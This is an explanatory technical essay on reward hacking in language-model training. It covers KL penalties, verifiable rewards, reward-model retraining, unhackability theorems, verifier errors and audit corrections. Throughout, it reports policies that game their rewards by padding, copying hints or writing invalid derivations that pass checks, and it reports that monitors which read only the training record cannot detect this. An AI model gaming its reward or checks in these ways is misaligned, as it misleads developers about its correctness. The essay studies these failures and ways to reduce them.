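Suppose a reward model gives every padded answer a bonus of $b$ points on top of its estimate of quality, $q$. If both answers in a pair are padded, the Bradley-Terry model predicts the labelers' choice from

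$$(q_1 + b) - (q_2 + b) = q_1 - q_2$$

Once the policy pads every answer, new comparisons of its outputs leave the reward model's padding bonus, $b$, unchanged. Labelers may dislike padding, but they have to choose one of two padded answers. Both answers receive the bonus, so it cancels, and the reward model can fit the labelers' choices perfectly with any value of $b$. Correcting the bonus requires some pairs to include a concise answer from an earlier policy, a person or a different model.

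To save money, a developer could also have the reward model label the policy's new outputs, then retrain it on those labels. Suppose the reward model assigns probability $p$ to a padded answer being better than a concise one, and samples its labels with that probability. A share $p$ of the labels then favors padding, so retraining reproduces $p$, along with its error, however many labels the model produces.

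Mixing in labels from outside changes this. If a share $s$ of each round's labels comes from people who prefer the padded answer with probability $t$, and each round fits the reward model exactly to that round's labels, then

$$p_{n+1} = (1-s)\,p_n + s\,t$$

With $p_0 = 0.8$, $t = 0.2$ and only 10 percent outside labels, the reward model scores the concise answer higher after seven rounds. But this result depends heavily on how the reward model labels its share. If it always picks the answer it scores higher, $p$ rises to $0.9 + 0.1 \cdot 0.2 = 0.92$ after the first round and stays there. Outside labels would have to make up more than 62.5 percent of the total to reverse this. If the people are misled too, so that $t$ is 0.6, even a reward model trained only on their labels will score the padded answer higher.

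Experiments with labels generated inside the training loop have had mixed results at best. Ackermann and colleagues tested a baseline that samples new responses from the policy, adds synthetic labels and retrains the reward model on them. It did worse than ordinary PPO with a fixed reward model in three of four settings. With a Qwen2.5 policy, for example, it won 72.8 percent of summary comparisons, compared with 80.5 percent for PPO. They found no public code for the method and wrote their own version, so the original might do better.

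Baldo and colleagues retrained the original counseling reward model on the exploits their system had found. They built about 15,000 pairs of responses, in which one response triggered no penalty and the other triggered at least one, and added them to the model's original 30,000 training examples. A policy trained against the new reward model also hacked it, mostly in new ways. The two reward models' accuracies on test data were 78.5 and 78.6 percent.

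They conclude that a policy will probably find other exploits even after a developer corrects specific biases. But the way they chose the labels may also have contributed to this problem. The preferred response in each new pair had to rank in the top quarter of the original reward model's scores, so the new labels could reward any error the system had not yet discovered. A reward model retrained on psychologists' verdicts might have been harder to exploit.

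Updating the reward throughout training did not prevent failure in one experiment with a video generator. Before each generator update, Su and colleagues refitted their reward model to the generator's latest videos for up to ten steps. In one version, they trained the generator to reach a fixed target score. The amount of motion in its videos rose from 68 to between 84 and 90, depending on the learning rate, and then fell below 20. The videos had become almost still, which raised their scores for smoothness and consistency.

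The reward model could barely tell real videos from generated ones and scored both at about 0.55. The generator never reached the target of 0.9, so every update kept pushing it further. In the stable version, the push stops when a generated video scores as high as a real one for the same prompt, and a second term keeps the generated video's internal features close to the real one's. The motion score was still above 80 after 600 steps. It is unclear whether overall quality improved, because the main results give an average of 84.1 over six measures, up from 81.4 before training, but the paper's detailed list of runs gives averages of only about 81 at the same step.

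The real videos are examples of acceptable output that stay fixed during training, which the generator and reward model cannot produce themselves. Cooper's answer key has the same role in mathematics. For open-ended answers, the closest equivalent is a set of careful human verdicts. Groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, supplied the correct answers to Wen and colleagues' passage questions. Doing this for every training example would be too expensive, but it is affordable for a sample.

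A developer could check whether the ordinary labels are getting worse by mixing questions with verified answers into each labeling batch and tracking how often labelers accept a wrong response. In Wen and colleagues' study, that rate was higher for the trained model than for the initial one. If it rises from one batch to the next, the labelers need more time or better tools before the developer trains another reward model on their labels.

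## Why the three measures together leave reward hacking possible

A KL penalty, verifiable rewards and reward-model retraining each reduce some errors in the reward, but each depends on an assumption, has a drawback and leaves other errors in place.

| Measure | Error it reduces | Assumption it needs | Cost | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | High scores for responses unlike the reference policy's | The reward is accurate near the reference policy and has no heavy-tailed errors | Slower learning, including of rare good responses | Exploits that the reference policy already uses, and small changes with large consequences |
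| Verifiable rewards | Labelers' biases and a reward model's extrapolation | A program can check what the developers care about | Writing and auditing answer keys and tests; many tasks do not qualify | Whatever the check omits, and wrong responses that pass |
| Retraining the reward model | Wrong scores for the current policy's outputs | Labelers recognize the errors, and the comparisons include better responses | New labels, computation and time in every round | Errors that labelers share, and new exploits between rounds |

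Combining the measures would stop most reward hacking if they failed on different exploits. If each measure stopped 90 percent of exploits and their failures were independent, 1 exploit in 1,000 would get past all three. If they all missed the same exploits, 1 in 10 would.

The failures of the three measures overlap. The KL penalty and retraining both target errors on unfamiliar outputs, and Ackermann and colleagues describe the penalty as an alternative to updating the reward, which can be costly. Neither mainly targets omissions in the reward, and a verifier can add new ones.

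A mathematics answer with the right final number and a plausible but invalid derivation can get past all three measures. An answer matcher accepts it. If the reference policy writes such answers 10 percent of the time, a policy that always writes them can have a KL divergence from it of only 2.3 nats. Retraining the reward model will not correct the score if labelers miss the flaw. Wang and colleagues give a similar example, in which a flawed proxy scores a valid proof and a fabricated argument equally. They argue that training then favors whichever is easier to produce.

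The measures can also weaken one another. A strong KL penalty keeps the policy's outputs similar to ones labelers have already compared, so a new round of labels adds little, while a weak penalty lets the policy move far from the labeled data before the next round. If the developer replaces the reward model with a verifier, labelers may stop reading the outputs, and then nobody notices what the verifier doesn't check.

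### How errors add up across rounds

A developer who retrains the reward model in rounds must choose a reference policy for the KL penalty each round. If the reference is the policy from the end of the previous round, the penalty does not measure how far the policy moved in earlier rounds.

Let $\pi_0$ be the original policy and $r_k$ the reward in round $k$. If every round reaches its optimum, the closed-form solution gives, leaving out the normalizing constants,

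$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\, e^{r_1/\beta}, \qquad \pi_2 \propto \pi_1\, e^{r_2/\beta} = \pi_0\, e^{(r_1+r_2)/\beta}, \qquad \ldots, \qquad \pi_n \propto \pi_0 \exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{k=1}^{n} r_k\right)$$

The earlier result for reference resets is the special case in which the reward never changes.

To see what happens to errors, split each reward into the true reward $r^*$, an error $e$ that all the reward models share, and an error $\varepsilon_k$ specific to round $k$:

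$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} r_k = n\,(r^* + e) + \sum_{k=1}^{n} \varepsilon_k$$

The error shared across all $n$ rounds counts $n$ times. Independent errors partly cancel, so their sum typically grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. After four rounds, the shared error has grown fourfold, while the sum of the independent errors has typically only doubled. If the developer restarts from the original policy and uses it as the reference, the optimum is $\pi_n \propto \pi_0\, e^{r_n/\beta}$, and the shared error counts once.

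Suppose the original policy pads 10 percent of its answers and $\beta = 0.2$. A padded answer is worth 0.2 points less than a concise one, but every reward model overrates padding by 0.5 points, so padded answers score 0.3 points higher. For comparison, suppose only the first reward model makes this mistake and the later ones score padding correctly. The table shows the share of padded answers at the optimum of each round.

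| Round | Error in every round, last policy as reference | Error in every round, restart | Error in round 1 only, last policy as reference | Error in round 1 only, restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 69% | 33% | 15% | 4% |
| 3 | 91% | 33% | 6% | 4% |
| 4 | 98% | 33% | 2% | 4% |

Restarting keeps the shared error from accumulating, but a third of the answers are still padded. It also keeps correct scores from accumulating, so when only the first reward model is wrong, using the last policy as the reference leads to slightly less padding by round 4 than restarting does.

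The optimum depends on the reference policy and the reward, not on the parameters a round starts from. In theory, a developer could therefore keep training the latest policy, measure the divergence from $\pi_0$, and reach the same optimum as they would by restarting.

In practice, the starting point matters because a policy can only learn from responses it still writes. In the table, a corrected reward model quickly undoes the damage of the first round, but the policy that Wolf and colleagues trained continuously never recovered. Their KL coefficient was too small to test the formula, but policies built on earlier rounds did begin the fourth round already far from the original policy.

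A verifier applies the same rule in every round, so its errors repeat. A wrong answer that passes becomes more likely relative to rejected answers with each round.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Better reward models reduce the shared error, but it is worth asking whether any imperfect reward would be completely safe to maximize. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ that the rewards rank in opposite order:

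$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Here $J$ is a policy's average total reward. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Their main theorem applies when the environment has finitely many states and actions, the reward depends only on the current state and action, and the set of policies contains an open set. The last condition means that the set includes some policy and every policy with sufficiently similar action probabilities. A pair of rewards can then be unhackable only in two uninteresting cases, when one of the rewards gives every policy in the set the same value or when the two rewards rank all the policies identically.

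The theorem relies on averaging. Suppose that a sound solution has a true reward of 1, a lucky guess 0.3 and a wrong answer 0, while the proxy gives them 1, 1 and 0. This proxy never ranks a worse answer above a better one. But it can rank a worse policy above a better one:

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Half sound solutions, half wrong answers | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only lucky guesses | 1 | 0.3 |

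Moving from the first policy to the second doubles the proxy reward and lowers the true one.

If the policy had to write the same kind of answer every time, only three policies would remain, and the proxy would not reverse the order of any two. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies and any true reward, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes explicit the original proof's assumption that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) do not all lie on one line. Along a line, any reward that is not constant rises steadily in one direction, so two such rewards either agree on every comparison or disagree on all of them.

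The second theorem guarantees only that some safe proxy exists, not that the developer's proxy is safe. With two problems instead of one, the proxy in the example is hackable even if the policy never randomizes. Getting both answers right by luck earns 2 points from the proxy but only 0.6 in true reward. Solving one problem soundly and getting the other wrong earns 1 point from the proxy and 1 in true reward.

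Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen to show how demanding the requirement is. If all three rooms matter equally, a proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. Roughly, the details a proxy leaves out must not matter more in total than any single detail it includes, a standard that few software test suites could meet.

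The theorem still applies under a KL penalty if the reference policy gives every token some probability, because the policies within a fixed divergence of it, however small, contain an open set. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem also applies to the set of all policies whose proxy reward is close to the maximum and to the set of all nearly deterministic policies. A tighter KL limit can reduce how much true reward the policy loses, but it cannot rule out a loss.

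The theorem probably does not strictly apply to language models. A response of limited length has finitely many possible states, since the state is the text so far. But a network with a fixed number of parameters cannot make every small change to the probabilities of possible texts, so the policies it can represent probably contain no open set. In that case, the theorem does not establish whether an unhackable proxy exists. Skalse and colleagues give examples of infinite policy sets that contain no open set, some with an unhackable proxy and some without.

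They call their definition arguably too strict, since it counts a pair of policies even if training would never visit both. For example, a policy might have a low proxy reward and a very high true reward, but training on the proxy would be unlikely to find it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the definition in *Correlated Proxies* as less strict. That definition compares the optimized policy only with the reference policy.

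### When verifier reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study when training does pass through such a pair of policies. They assume a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones, and exact gradient updates in very small steps. Let $p_G$ be the probability of a correct response and $p_H$ the probability of a wrong response that the verifier accepts. The average reward is then the acceptance rate, $p = p_G + p_H$, and the wrong share of accepted responses is $q = p_H/p$. Since $p_G = p\,(1-q)$, correctness changes at the rate

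$$\frac{dp_G}{dt} = (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt} - p\,\frac{dq}{dt}$$

The first term is the gain from accepting more responses, and the second is the loss from more of the accepted responses being wrong. If the acceptance rate rises from 60 to 80 percent while the share of accepted responses that are wrong rises from 20 to 50 percent, the share of all responses that are both accepted and correct falls from 48 to 40 percent.

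Whether the wrong share grows depends on how the policy's parameters connect the different kinds of response. Write $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ for the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct, wrongly accepted and rejected responses. Each gradient is the direction in parameter space that makes that kind of response more likely. Moya and colleagues show that

$$\frac{d}{dt} \ln\frac{p_H}{p_G} = p(1-p)\left[(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\|s_H - s_G\|^2\right]$$

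The first term in the brackets, leakage, is positive if the change that favors correct responses over rejected ones also favors accepted errors over correct responses. The second term, hack bias, is never negative. For given gradients, it grows with $q$ because accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to how common they already are.

The test used a contextual bandit, a simplified problem in which the policy makes one choice per prompt. Leakage started at −1 and hack bias at $4q$, so the formula predicts that the wrong share will initially rise if it starts above 25 percent. When the wrong share started at 10 percent, correctness improved throughout. At 30 percent, correctness first improved and then declined, and at 50 percent it declined from the beginning. The verifier reward rose in all three cases.

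The features of the rejected responses also mattered. In another comparison, the versions started with the same acceptance rate and wrong share and differed only in these features. Correctness fell almost immediately in one version, later in another and never in a third. Measuring a verifier's error rate before training is therefore not enough to tell whether training will reduce correctness.

An even simpler case has one prompt and one response of each kind, with a separate parameter for each. The formula then becomes

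$$\frac{d}{dt} \ln\frac{p_H}{p_G} = (1-p)(p_H - p_G)$$

When two responses are both accepted, the more common one gains on the other during training. In the earlier example, the test suite accepted 2 percent of wrong programs and the policy solved the problem 1 percent of the time, so two thirds of accepted programs were wrong. In this simple model, training would raise that share further. The closed-form solution predicts no change in the ratio between accepted responses, but it describes the optimum under a KL penalty, while this formula describes how the policy changes during training without one.

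### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that a developer cannot, in general, detect such a decline from records, even if the records contain every prompt, response, verdict, parameter and gradient.

The proof compares two worlds with the same verifier. In the first, every response the verifier accepts is correct, while in the second, some are wrong. Training uses only the verifier's decisions, so with the same random choices, the policy writes the same responses, gets the same rewards and makes the same updates in both worlds, leaving identical records at every step. A monitor that examines only the record therefore raises an alarm in both worlds or in neither, so its detection rate in the second world equals its false-alarm rate in the first.

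Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong does not help identify which ones. However the accepted responses are labeled correct or wrong, swapping all the labels leaves the record unchanged. A monitor that judges a response correctly under one labeling therefore misjudges it under the other. For the same reason, no remedy that uses only the record is guaranteed to work, because an update that makes wrong responses rarer under one labeling makes correct responses rarer under the other.

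This covers the KL penalty, which depends only on the policy and its reference. Moya and colleagues do derive a limit on how much harm a penalized policy can do. If training starts at the reference policy with acceptance rate $p_0$, then

$$D_{\text{KL}} \leq \frac{1-p_0}{\beta} \qquad \text{and} \qquad |p_H - p_{H,\text{ref}}| \leq \sqrt{\frac{D_{\text{KL}}}{2}}$$

where $p_{H,\text{ref}}$ is the probability of an accepted error under the reference policy. The limit is weak at common coefficients. With $p_0 = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the divergence can reach 14 nats, and the second bound exceeds 1, so it excludes nothing. To guarantee by this route that accepted errors rise by at most 10 percentage points, $\beta$ would have to be at least 35, for a reward that never exceeds 1.

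Gradient regularization has the same limitation because it also uses only the reward and the policy. If a verifier accepted every response, the reward's gradient would be zero and the method would change nothing, no matter how many responses were wrong.

The impossibility result concerns a guarantee for every possible assignment of correct and wrong labels. A monitor with some knowledge of the task can exclude many of them. For example, a programmer uses knowledge that is not in the record when they read an accepted program and see that it stores the expected outputs.

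Of the three measures, only reward-model retraining adds new judgments of quality. A KL penalty adds none, and a fixed verifier keeps applying the same rule. Retraining helps only to the extent that the new labels are correct.

### Correcting training with audits

Moya and colleagues propose to supply the missing information by auditing some of the accepted responses to see whether they are correct. The trainer uses the errors found to estimate the direction in parameter space that makes accepted errors more likely, then subtracts a multiple of that direction from the update. This amounts to lowering the reward for the errors found.

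The subtraction can also make correct responses less likely, because they share parameters with the errors. Moya and colleagues therefore propose projected audit correction, which removes the part of the correction that would change how fast acceptance grows. If a correction leaves that growth unchanged, any reduction it causes in accepted errors must come with an equal increase in correct responses.

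The corrected update provably makes accepted errors less likely and correct responses more likely under two main conditions. The audits must cover every accepted error that the policy can produce, and the correction must be strong enough to outweigh the verifier's push toward errors. Partial audits can also work if the updates from the errors found point in roughly the same direction as those from the rest. A trainer who audits a random quarter of accepted responses can count each error found four times, which gives the right direction on average but makes individual updates noisier.

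The language-model experiment used Qwen2-0.5B on an artificial task. Each prompt gave six digits and a rule for replacing each digit with two digits, so the full answer had twelve digits. The verifier checked only the last two. Every prompt also contained a hint whose last two digits were correct but which had at least one mistake before them, so copying the hint earned full reward for a wrong answer.

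Moya and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that the verifier rejects. They then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds without a KL penalty, sampling 320 responses per run. The table gives averages over five runs on test prompts.

| Training | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | 2.2% | 97.2% |
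| GRPO with simple audit correction, all accepted responses audited | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| GRPO with projected audit correction, all accepted responses audited | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO with simple audit correction, one quarter audited | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| GRPO with projected audit correction, one quarter audited | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Without audits, the verifier's acceptance rate rose from 69.5 to 99.4 percent while the policy almost stopped solving the task. Auditing a quarter of accepted responses prevented this with an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for full auditing.

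The projection did not improve the final result, but it helped earlier. After five rounds with full auditing, projected correction reached 85.0 percent correctness on a separate set of prompts, while the simple version reached 65.6 percent. The two versions used different numbers of audits, so the comparison does not show which one improves correctness more per label.

The conditions made the exploit easier to learn and easier to correct. The model had learned to copy hints before reinforcement learning began, the same trick worked on every prompt, and the audits were always right. In an ordinary set of programming tasks, errors may have little in common, so we would learn less about the others from finding one.

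Audits can fail for the same reason as retraining, because human auditors also make mistakes, especially if training has made wrong answers more convincing, as in Wen and colleagues' study. If an auditor approves a wrong answer, the correction subtracts nothing. Rejecting a correct answer makes the policy less likely to write it.

### Evidence from developers' systems

Outsiders rarely know enough about a commercial model's training to tell which measure failed, or even whether the developer used a KL penalty. Published recipes offer clearer evidence of hacking during training. For example, the *Tulu 3* policy exploited its constraint checks even though its developers combined verifiable rewards with a KL penalty.

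Moya and colleagues cite Anthropic's November 2025 study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* as evidence that hacking learned during training can generalize to broader misalignment. The errors that the three measures leave may therefore cause damage beyond the tasks whose reward was wrong.

Cheating on an evaluation is weaker evidence about training, because the model might have learned the shortcut from a faulty reward or found it for the first time during the test. Helff and colleagues could connect shortcuts to the reward only by training an open model themselves.

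A model that does not cheat on an evaluation may still be able to cheat, as UK AISI found with three commercial models. A low rate of cheating could mean that the training rewards were sound, that the developer removed easy exploits, or that later training taught the model not to use the exploits it had learned. To distinguish these explanations, outsiders would need to know which rewards the developer used, how often the trained policy's wrong responses earned those rewards, and how far the policy had moved from its original reference model.
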